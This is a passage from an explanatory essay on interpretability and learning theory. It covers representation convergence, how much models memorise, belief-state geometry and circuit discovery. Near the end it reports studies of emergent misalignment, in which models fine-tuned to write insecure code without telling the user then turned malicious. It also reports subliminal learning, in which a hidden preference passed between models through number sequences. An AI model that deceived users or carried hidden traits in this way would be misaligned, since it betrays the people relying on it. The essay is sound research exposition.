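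Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more similar simply because they are larger. One reason is that researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for size, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured the similarity each time. These scores show how similar two networks of that size look by chance.

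After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that compare the arrangement of all items. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), measures based on neighbours, including the kind Huh and colleagues used, kept a clear upward trend. But networks that matched in which items were neighbours did not match in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. Two networks might both place beagles and dachshunds close together, for example, but arrange dogs, lorries and trees quite differently. If so, a researcher who understood one network could expect similar groupings in another, but could not assume that its large-scale directions would carry over.

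Even the loss of global agreement is disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that local and global measures differ in more than scale, because lists of neighbours ignore exact distances and most global measures depend on them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that four studies reached conflicting conclusions because they used different scales of comparison, measured different things and followed different test procedures. Gröger and colleagues' correction sets its threshold by the largest score among the random pairings, and this choice could account for the missing global trend.

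The number of test items matters too, and *From Plato to Aristotle* tests the neighbour measure on progressively larger sets. In a set of a thousand pictures, a dachshund's nearest neighbours may be dogs of any breed, so two networks can agree if both recognise dogs. In a set of a million, the nearest neighbours may be dachshunds of the same colour in the same pose, so the networks agree only if they weigh small details similarly. A score from a small set can therefore show that networks share broad categories without showing that they share a detailed picture of the world.

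Another objection is that any agreement between networks may come from human data. People photograph things that interest them and write captions about the same things, using categories they already have. A vision network and a language model could agree because both learned from these records, even if the world could be divided up in many other ways. Satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also designed the instruments and chose where to point them. Agreement on simple features doesn't answer this objection. Edge detectors are close to the most efficient way to encode small patches of a photograph, so many networks would probably find them, but nobody has a comparable argument for detectors of dogs or trees.

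Shared data alone can't create agreement, however, because networks could store the same records in many different ways, as the recurrent networks and transformers did with the walks on a grid. The objection is mainly about how far the agreement will extend, which matters more for the natural abstraction hypothesis than for someone who only wants to interpret today's language models.

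## How much of what a network knows is detail that cannot be compressed?

The networks in the previous section had short laws to learn, but much of what a language model has to learn doesn't follow from any law. Newton's mechanics is enough to predict where Neptune will be next year, but nobody could derive the names of the astronomers who discovered it.

This contrast makes Sutton's claim about endless complexity partly testable. Some knowledge, such as mathematics and basic physics, is highly compressible because a few principles generate the rest. Someone who forgot a theorem could prove it again. Other knowledge, such as history and much of biology, consists mostly of separate details, and someone who forgets one can't recover it from the others. There is a simple argument that this second kind makes up most of a language model's knowledge. The next word in a text about Tudor England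 depends on particular people and dates, which a network has to learn because it can't derive them from general principles.

The opposing view is that a big network doesn't have to be complicated. More parameters give training a larger space to search, so it may find a simple solution that a small network would have missed. The usual reply is that well-trained language models waste little of their capacity. If a general method needs only a hundredth of a network's parameters, the network will learn it, then use the rest for other methods and finally for facts, because there is always more to learn about the text on the internet. Both sides can therefore agree that a network contains simple methods, but they disagree about how much else it contains.

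### How many bits fit in a parameter?

To measure capacity, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on data without any pattern. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was a random choice from 2,048 options, so specifying a sequence takes 64 × log₂ 2048 = 704 bits. A network can't generalise from such data, so it must have memorised whatever it learns. The amount is

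bits memorised = bits needed to specify the data − bits still needed with the network's help,

where the last quantity is the trained network's total surprise at the data. The researchers used larger and larger datasets until the amount stopped rising. A network with 6.86 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 complete sequences.

The networks stored an average of about 3.5 bits per parameter, and the paper's overall estimate is 3.6. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the extra bits added very little capacity. The true capacity could be somewhat higher, because training doesn't always find the best possible weights.

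At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, since the networks tested had at most 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues note that one recent 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store at most one bit for every 520 training tokens. Even if it used all its capacity for details, it would leave out nearly all the details in its training text.

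Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a lower figure of 2 bits per parameter, or 2 gigabytes for the same model. They measured knowledge of facts written as tuples, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The figure held even when they reduced each parameter to 8 bits. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

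The gap probably comes in part from what each study counts. Morris and colleagues count any improvement in predicting a random sequence, even if the network couldn't recite it, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a network can retrieve and use in other tasks. A usable fact presumably takes more capacity to store. The set-up can matter even more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and very small transformers, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

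Obscure facts take up so much room in a model that people can estimate its size from how many it recalls. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does this for models whose parameter counts outsiders can't inspect. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

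Ordinary text, unlike random tokens, contains patterns that a network can generalise from. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on web pages, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on more text than they could memorise, they memorised less and predicted new text better. The researchers suggest that a network at capacity can save space only by sharing information between passages. They also calculate that current models train on far too much text for anyone to tell from a model's loss whether an average passage was in its training data.

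This seems to favour the view that large networks find simple solutions, but "generalisation" has a broad meaning here. Morris and colleagues compared each network with a reference network, which in one version was larger and predicted text better, and counted as memorised only what the reference could not predict equally well. A large reference network can also predict that Washington is the capital of the United States, so this fact counts as generalisation, although no law implies it. The measurements separate what is peculiar to one passage from what many passages share, whether that is a law or a fact.

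### Can people remove most of a network?

If a trained network were a simple solution that left most of the network's capacity unused, people should be able to remove most of the network. The lottery ticket hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. Frankle and Carbin proposed it in 2018, as *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains. The hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains, by luck, a much smaller subnetwork that could learn the task about as well on its own. In tests on two standard sets of small pictures, these subnetworks were less than 10% to 20% of the size of the full networks. A larger network contains more possible subnetworks, so scale would improve the odds of finding a good solution without making the solution more complicated.

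Liu and Tegmark, in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, found redundancy in networks that learned the function y = x². An earlier theory predicted that doubling the number of parameters would divide the squared error by 16, but it only halved the error. Wider networks turned out to contain more "winning tickets", which are subnetworks that each approximate the function, and to combine their outputs. This explains the halving, because averaging twice as many independent estimates cuts the squared error in half. A person who understood one ticket would understand most of the large network, since the others do the same job. But predicting text is very different from squaring a number, so this result doesn't establish whether a language model's extra parameters also hold copies.

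The evidence for large networks is weaker, because later experiments showed that the lottery ticket hypothesis in its original form fails for them. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) contrasts this hypothesis with another possible explanation, that extra parameters give training more directions for escaping bad solutions. Under either explanation, a large network could succeed without needing all its parameters after training.

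Pruning, which means deleting some of a trained network's weights, is a direct test of how far the network can be compressed. Researchers removed 60% of the weights of OPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters, with only a minor loss of accuracy. They had to choose the weights carefully, because the simpler method of deleting the smallest ones worked only up to about 10% and failed completely beyond 30%. OPT dates from 2022 and was trained on much less text per parameter than current models, so it may have had spare capacity that they lack. Even the pruned OPT has 70 billion weights, which is far from a short description.

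Two other results suggest that larger networks are more compressible, but neither establishes this for language models. In small image classifiers, the effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights noticeably affects the loss, fell as the networks grew. However, the calculation used only about 100 directions in networks with up to 1.6 million parameters, so it may have missed much of what they had learned. The other result concerns mathematical guarantees about how well a model will handle new data, which are stronger for more compressible models. Larger language models got better guarantees, but only after training in a special compressible form that made them much worse at predicting text than ordinary models.

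Quantisation keeps all the weights and stores each one with fewer digits. Doubleword's *In search of wasted bits* lists the formats in which AI laboratories release open-weight models, and several use about 4 bits per weight. A weight stored in 4 bits can hold at most 4 bits of information, which is close to the capacity that Morris and colleagues estimated. They also mention work in which language models kept much of their usefulness at fewer than 2 bits per parameter. Either those models weren't storing as much as they could, or they lost mostly rare knowledge that the tests hardly checked.

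Quantisation does very little to make a network easier to understand. A model with 4-bit weights takes up a quarter of the space it would with 16-bit weights, but it has the same number of weights and the same connections between them. Describing what groups of weights do would compress the network in a way that helps people understand it.

### A long tail of skills

Many skills, such as closing a bracket in computer code, rhyming in Portuguese or converting Roman numerals, apply more widely than a single fact but less widely than a universal law. According to the quanta hypothesis, a network's abilities are a large collection of such skills, called quanta, which the network learns roughly in order of how much each one improves its predictions. The less useful skills form a long tail, each needed more rarely than the one before.

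A short calculation shows what this implies. Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed in a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive number, and that a network has learned the first n skills. The error that remains comes from all the skills after n, and adding up their shares gives

remaining error ∝ 1/n^α.

If α is 0.25, for example, halving the remaining error takes 16 times as many skills, and quartering it takes 256 times as many. The error never reaches zero, but it falls along a smooth curve called a power law. Language models also tend to improve this way as they grow.

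Under this hypothesis, Sutton's word "endless" means that there is always another skill to learn. But the network is complex only because it has many parts, like the railway timetable, and each skill could still be easy to understand.

The smooth curve is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, however. Liu and Tegmark's networks for y = x² also improved along a power law, and they did so by adding more copies of one solution. Researchers can't tell from a curve of performance against size whether a larger network contains more for a person to learn or hardly anything new, so they have to look at what the added parameters do.

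What counts as one skill is also unclear. Converting Roman numerals could be one skill or a dozen, and a network might share part of it with ordinary addition. If rare skills mostly combine parts of common ones, a person could understand many of them with little extra effort, and the explanation would be much shorter than the number of skills suggests.

The most useful things for a network to learn are also not necessarily the simplest. A network may learn a short physical law late in training if breaking that law adds little to its error. Programs that generate video sometimes get the texture of water right but show it flowing in impossible ways, perhaps because most of the error they learn from is in the texture.

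### Separating recitation from general skill

If researchers could distinguish the weights that store particular passages from those that serve many purposes, they would know how much of a network consists of detail. One idea is to use the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from their trained values.

If a network uses a direction in weight space for grammar, nudging the weights along it worsens predictions in almost every sentence, so the average loss rises steeply. Nudging them along a direction used only to recite one advertisement greatly worsens predictions of that advertisement but of no other text, so the average loss barely changes. Researchers can therefore sort directions by the curvature of the average loss and delete the flattest ones, without knowing in advance what the network has memorised.

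*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) applied this kind of editing to text that a language model could recite. Given the beginning of an advertisement that asks whether the reader ever wanted a window into family history, the original model continued with the stock reply that historical records provide one, while the edited model wrote a different question in the same style. Given the numbers 037, 047, 057 and so on up to 147, both models continued correctly to 197 and then wrote 008. The original followed this with 018 and 028, and the edited model with 019 and 029. A competing method of removing memorised text sometimes caused much more damage, leaving the model repeating the word "measure".

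In these examples, the edited model lost the exact wording but kept the grammar, the style and the ability to continue a simple pattern, as we would expect if recitation and general skill used largely different directions. The separation can't be perfect, though, because a direction looks flat when it is rarely useful, and a rarely useful direction may still hold a general rule. The directions for a language that appears in one document in a million would look nearly as flat as those for an advertisement, even if the network had learned the language's grammar as compact rules.

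A related measure is also unreliable for individual cases. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied networks that generate images, and measured how the loss curves as the image changes, rather than as the weights change. During training, the curvature for training images separated from the curvature for new images at about the point where the network began memorising. But the curvature at a given image did not show how many copies of it were in the training data. The curvature also peaked only when memorisation was already high, so the peak couldn't serve as an early warning.

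### Does anyone have to read the facts?

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model really stored 3.6 gigabytes of separate facts. That is about 600 million words of plain text, which would take nearly 14 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. It would take even longer if the facts were written in ordinary English, which is much less compact than the format behind the estimate. The 3.6 gigabytes would be 12,000 times the size of the 300-kilobyte manual in the earlier example.

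But people can understand a telephone directory, like the timetable, without reading all of it, because they know its format. If a network stored facts in an equally regular format, the number of facts would hardly matter. The explanation would consist of the format, a way to look up facts, and an account of whatever else the network does.

Researchers have located much of a transformer's factual knowledge in the layers of neurons between its attention steps, identified single neurons that control specific facts, and inserted thousands of new facts by calculating changes to the weights. *Challenge*, a July 2026 post by Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague, points out that none of this explains how the weights store facts. It proposes a test: someone who understands the storage should be able to write the weights by hand and produce a network that holds as many facts as a trained one.

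Their facts each consist of two input tokens and a label, all matched at random. A person's first name, surname and sport are a good comparison. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to determine "basketball", since Michael Phelps is a swimmer, so the network has to store the combination. The hand-written network does this in three steps:

1. It assigns a group of neurons to each label. Basketball might get neurons 1, 2 and 3, and swimming neurons 1, 4 and 5. Groups can overlap, because there are more labels than neurons.
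2. It sets the input weights so that all the neurons for the correct label stay silent. For "Michael Jordan", neurons 1, 2 and 3 output exactly zero, while some of the others are active.
3. It gives each label a negative score for every active neuron in its group. Basketball scores zero, and any label with at least one active neuron scores less, so basketball wins.

When only 90% of the facts had to be right, a trained network stored about 9.7 times as many facts as this network did at the same size. In both networks, the number of facts grew in proportion to the number of parameters. When the researchers wrote only the input weights by hand and let training set the output weights, the gap shrank to a factor of 3.5. AI agents that worked on the challenge soon seemed to close the remaining gap, although nobody had yet checked their solutions carefully.

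Even if people designed a network that stored as many facts as a trained one, that would not show that they understand how the trained one stores them. The two researchers also found a design for slightly wider networks that stores every possible fact perfectly, but they doubt that training would ever produce it. The trained networks they examined seem to mark the correct label with active neurons instead of silent ones, and their weights are less tidy. The same difficulty arose with the networks that learned to combine rearrangements, where several short descriptions fitted the results.

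Knowing the format may also be less useful for a network than for a directory. Someone can change one telephone number in a directory without touching the others, but a network that packs facts tightly has to use each weight for many facts. In one efficient scheme for a related kind of layer, adding a fact means adjusting the weights for all the earlier ones. A researcher could understand such a scheme perfectly and still be unable to point to where a particular fact is stored. They could look it up only by running the network, which doesn't require understanding it.

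Some facts matter enough that people would want to find them even without knowing what to ask. The street network might have stored an exception to the usual right-of-way rule for a single junction. Neither a description of the format nor a manual explaining average performance would include that junction. Knowing the format would still help with the search, because a researcher who recognised stored facts could set most of them aside and look more closely at what remained. But the researcher would have to tell facts from general methods, and Bushnaq and his colleague don't assume that networks keep the two cleanly apart.

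Engineers could also keep most facts out of the network. *Updates* (Artzi, 2026) describes limited memory language models, which store knowledge in an external database instead of their parameters. The designers choose the format of the facts, and anyone can read, correct or delete an entry. The first version's answers were more factual and could be traced to their source, but it was brittle and seriously limited in what it could express and how far it could grow. Some of these problems may be ordinary engineering ones. It may also be hard to decide what belongs in the database, because the long tail contains so much that is neither quite a fact nor quite a skill.

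## Can changes in a network's representations be predicted?

A network's representations change in two ways. While the network processes an input, its activations change as evidence arrives, but its weights stay the same. If the street network received video instead of single pictures, a ball rolling out between parked cars might strengthen its representation of a nearby child. During training, the weights change too, so the same video produces different activations afterwards. Predicting the two kinds of change takes different theories. The network's updates within an input can be compared with Bayes' rule, the mathematical ideal for updating on evidence, but exact theories of learning exist only for simplified networks.

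### A short recipe with a long result

If much of what a network learns is incompressible detail, people may understand how it learns much better than what it has learned. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand this code in courses. After training, however, millions of weights contain what the network has learned, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

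Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to the source of the information, since people wrote the code but most of the information in the weights comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies either fact. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. They conclude that the learning rule, the architecture and the training objective may be all that people can describe compactly, at least for now. They accept that someone may eventually find a readable description of trained networks, and say that a useful one would let people write a powerful network without training it.

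People can understand how a network is trained without being able to predict what it will learn. Training could be computationally irreducible, like the cellular automaton rule 110, in which case there would be no shortcut, and nobody could find out what a network will learn without training it.

Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of by its individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording think comparing brains to gases in this way is misleading. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life. Many researchers who try to predict learning in artificial networks hope the comparison works for those networks.

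### Updating a belief about three hidden states

Suppose a process outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states. State A always outputs 0 and moves to B, B always outputs 1 and moves to C, and C outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to A. An observer who starts watching partway through must infer the state from the digits. The observer's belief state is a list η of three probabilities, which Bayes' rule updates after each digit x:

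new η = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, outputs x and moves to state j. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Digits seen | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
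| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, the first 1 can't have come from A. It came from B with probability 1/3, which leaves the process in C, or from C with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which leaves it in A. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives 2/3 for C and 1/3 for A.

An observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen a 1 followed by a 0 make the same prediction about the next digit. But for the digit after that, the first observer gives 0 a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/4. A network that kept only its prediction of the next digit would lose this difference and make worse predictions later.

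### A fractal in the activations

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent belief states. Its main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Every state can output every token, so an observer never becomes certain of the state. The observer's belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new token maps the triangle into a smaller region of itself, and repeating this produces copies within copies. The possible belief states therefore form a fractal, which can be calculated without looking at any network.

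The researchers trained a transformer to predict the tokens, then trained a linear probe to estimate the three probabilities from the transformer's 64 activations. The probe's estimates reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers trained it on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the estimates collapsed to the centre of the triangle, which shows that the probe could not have produced the fractal by itself.

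Another process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations closely matched those between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but not those between next-token predictions (0.31). The network had therefore kept information about tokens beyond the next one. No single layer contained the whole arrangement of belief states, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to recover it.

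A transformer can solve this task perfectly without a linear arrangement, as someone had already shown by setting the weights by hand. Shai and colleagues did not test how the network updates its beliefs.

### How attention limits the update

Bayes' rule works one step at a time, computing each belief from the one before. Attention instead handles all earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a first layer of attention could do under this constraint. It could start from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing and add a separate correction for each token:

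approximate belief = starting belief + sum over tokens of (belief given only that token − starting belief).

At each step, Mess3 moves to each of the other states with probability x, so evidence about its state keeps only 1 − 3x of its weight per step. If x is 0.15, that fraction is 0.55, and a token five places back counts for about 5% as much as the latest one. The trained network's attention declined at this rate, and its activations after the attention step formed the slightly wrong fractal that the formula predicts. The next part of the network turned this into the correct fractal, in a way that the researchers could not fully describe.

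More surprisingly, the theory predicts that one attention head will not be enough when x is above 1/3. The process then changes state so often that evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. This makes the factor negative, and attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did perform worse, and they represented the beliefs incompletely. In networks with two heads, one made the positive contributions and the other made the negative ones. Each state of Mess3 has its own token, and the formula matched the activations closely when the probability of that token was between 0.2 and 0.6. The match got gradually worse outside that range.

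### Tracking several things at once

Tracking one three-state process takes two dimensions, because the third probability follows from the other two. Tracking five such processes jointly can take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, because every combination of states needs its own probability. If the processes are independent given the tokens, a network can represent each one separately, which takes only 10 dimensions and loses no information.

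In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes of this size. Each of the 432 possible tokens stood for one combination of the five outputs, but nothing in the data indicated that tokens had parts. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations, and the beliefs about the different processes lay in nearly perpendicular planes. Larger networks, which had room for all 242 dimensions, behaved similarly.

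The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a given token is random or carries information about all five processes, so the observer's beliefs about the processes become linked, and keeping them separate loses information. Even so, the networks first settled on a simple and slightly wrong representation with about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. When there was a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better.

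*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to two agents whose actions are each other's inputs. An observer who sees all the actions can still keep a separate belief about each agent. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent has three possible actions, separate beliefs need 10 dimensions and a joint belief needs 26. The researchers found the separate beliefs in a trained transformer and replaced its belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This moved the transformer's predictions about 98% of the way to those an ideal observer would make with the new belief. The intervention did not work well for every process they tried.

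They also found that coarse-graining the agents' behaviour can destroy this separation, so the network needs more dimensions. This is probably because an observer who misses part of what passes between the agents can no longer separate one agent's actions from the other's. With cellular automata, by contrast, discarding detail often produced a simpler rule.

These results don't resolve the regress of mutual modelling, because the agents are small automata that follow fixed probabilities. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of sequences can be described as two agents reacting to each other, so such a description doesn't show that two agents exist. It may still require fewer dimensions.

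### How far does this reach beyond synthetic data?

In all four studies, the researchers wrote the process that generated the data, so they could calculate the ideal beliefs. The processes in the 2024 study had at most five hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000. Shai and colleagues expect the ideal belief state for natural language to have more dimensions than the network's activations and to be intractable to compute. A language model would have to compress its beliefs, and Shai and colleagues leave open what it would discard.

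They connect the theory to Othello, a somewhat more realistic case. The board position determines which moves can follow, so it is the belief state. This would explain why a network trained only on moves represents the board, although researchers had found that representation before anyone offered this explanation.

*Transformers learn factored representations* argues that the largest models should be under extreme pressure to separate their beliefs into parts, because they must track so much in a limited number of dimensions. The paper calls this extension plausible and says researchers will need new tools to find the parts when nobody knows in advance what they are. For now, the theory suggests what kind of structure to look for in a language model but can't predict what the model will believe after reading a particular page.

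### Which pattern does a network learn first?

In 2014, Saxe and colleagues derived the classic exact result about learning in linear networks, which have no non-linear steps. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a model for later work. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one table of weights and the result by another. It can't compute anything a single table couldn't, but it learns differently from a network with only one table.

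Suppose that the network learns the properties of living things. The difference between plants and animals affects many properties, so it is a strong pattern in the data, while the difference between two finches is a weak one. Let s be a pattern's strength in the data and a its strength in the network. The pattern passes through both layers, so a = u × v, where u and v are its strengths in the first and second layers. The time at which the network learns it follows in five steps:

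1. The error on this pattern is ½(s − uv)².
2. Training changes each layer in proportion to how much the change reduces the error, which depends on the other layer: τ du/dt = v(s − uv) and τ dv/dt = u(s − uv). The constant τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller.
3. If the layers start with equal strengths, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).
4. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a₀: a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)).
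5. The pattern reaches half its full strength when the denominator equals 2, which happens at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

If a₀ is 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at 0.75τ and a pattern of strength 2 at 1.32τ. When the stronger pattern is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 9% of its full strength. These stages arise because each layer can learn a pattern only as fast as the other layer passes it on, so learning starts slowly and then accelerates. In a one-layer network, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and patterns of every strength are half learned at about 0.69τ. A smaller a₀ separates the stages further in the two-layer network. Lowering it to 0.0001 doubles the gap between the two halfway times from 0.57τ to 1.15τ.

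Measuring s in the data before training lets us predict when each pattern will appear in the network's representations. The order resembles the one in the quanta hypothesis, under which networks learn the most useful skills first. But the derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights already line up with the patterns. These assumptions keep the patterns from interfering with each other.

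### Networks that are not linear

Theorists can also make accurate predictions about some very wide non-linear networks. With a common choice of starting weights, each weight barely moves during training, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call this lazy learning, and they can calculate the function the network will learn. But its internal representations hardly change, so the theory explains little about how representations develop. Representations do change in what theorists call rich learning, but the theory of it is less complete.

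The same network can learn in either way. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell but the weights hardly moved. The output scale, chosen before training, thus determined whether the network's weights came to reflect the simple structure behind the data.

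Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. As well as solvable cases, they point to simple laws that describe whole networks. One is that the curvature of the loss often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is now the size of each training step, and then stays there. The limit arises because, in a valley with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so once h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. They also cite the power laws that describe how a model's loss falls with its size and training data, though nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data.

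They compare very wide networks to a gas and describe the neurons as a population. Lillicrap and Kording's objection to this analogy is weaker at the start of training, when the neurons in a layer are interchangeable because their random weights come from the same distribution. It becomes stronger as the neurons specialise. The description can include specialised groups, such as the three in the imitation experiment, but a language model might have so many groups that listing them would be no easier than listing its features.

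Simon and colleagues accept that no unified theory covers non-linear networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and say learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Even with a successful theory, researchers might therefore be able to predict when a pattern will appear without knowing what it means. Simon and colleagues expect the next decade to settle ten open problems, including how to define a feature.

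### Why might learning come in stages?

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more general account of stages. It treats learning as Bayesian inference over all possible settings of the weights. After n training examples, the theory prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n,

leaving out smaller terms. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures a solution's complexity. It is low when many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well.

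Suppose one solution is simpler than another, with a λ lower by 10, but has a loss higher by 0.01. The simpler solution is more probable as long as 10 × ln n is greater than 0.01 × n, which is true up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, the more accurate solution is more probable. The switch can be abrupt, because the odds between the two solutions depend exponentially on the difference between 10 × ln n and 0.01 × n.

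In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use this result to argue that perfect training data may not be enough to make an AI system safe. If the intended behaviour is complex, training may favour a simpler but worse behaviour for a while, even though the data would eventually rule it out. They also cite experiments in which small language models first learned which tokens follow each other, then longer sequences, and later more complex structures such as nested brackets. The networks that tracked five noisy processes also began with the simpler representation.

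Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, however, so applying the theory to it requires assuming that more training steps have much the same effect as more examples. Researchers also estimate λ for solutions they already have. The theory is therefore better at explaining why stages might occur than at predicting what the next one will contain.

### Two surprises from 2025

Two experiments on language models used ordinary fine-tuning, a recipe that researchers understand completely in Lillicrap and Kording's sense, but the results still surprised them. In one, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting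 insecure code, such as a computer security class, so it apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

The shift along the "evil" persona vector is a partial explanation, and the theories of learning suggest why that shift might happen. In the formula for linear networks, a pattern with a larger starting strength a₀ grows sooner, and a model trained on a lot of fiction and news already represents malicious characters. In terms of singular learning theory, becoming malicious in general may also be a simpler change than becoming malicious only when writing code. Both suggestions are analogies, since neither theory covers fine-tuning a large language model.

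Chen and colleagues reported that, by comparing training data with persona vectors, they could predict before any training which data was likely to shift a model's character. This works only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

In the other experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy of the original model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning. The preference generally did not transfer if the two models had different starting weights.

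Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version takes four steps:

1. The two models, teacher and student, start with the same weights. Fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ.
2. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight.
3. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ.
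4. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is therefore proportional to Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which is never negative.

So a small step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and this is no longer guaranteed. The argument also requires the changes to be small enough that J stays nearly constant. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that this roughly holds when language models are fine-tuned.

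The theorem leaves much unexplained. The overlap could be tiny, and the proof doesn't show why a preference for owls transfers through numbers when some other part of Δ might not. In the experiment, the student was also trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote, not on the probabilities the teacher gave to every alternative. But the calculation uses only standard calculus, so researchers could have done it years earlier if they had thought to ask what one model can learn from another's numbers.

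## How much of a large model can be understood today?

Even with a good theory of learning, people would have to examine trained networks to find out what they do. This task could be tractable in two senses. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Researchers who study language models care more about coverage, which is how much of a model's behaviour their methods explain. People may be able to solve the cases that matter to them even when a problem is intractable in general, and a tractable problem can remain unsolved because nobody has built the right tool.

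### The difficulty of finding a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together produce a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to answer many of the questions people ask about circuits. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers of neurons. Transformers contain such layers too, so the results are also relevant to language models.

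One of the hard problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for a single input when all other neurons are switched off, or to show that no such circuit exists. The network, the input and the number u are given. For the street network, this might mean finding ten neurons that are enough to output "brake" for one particular picture.

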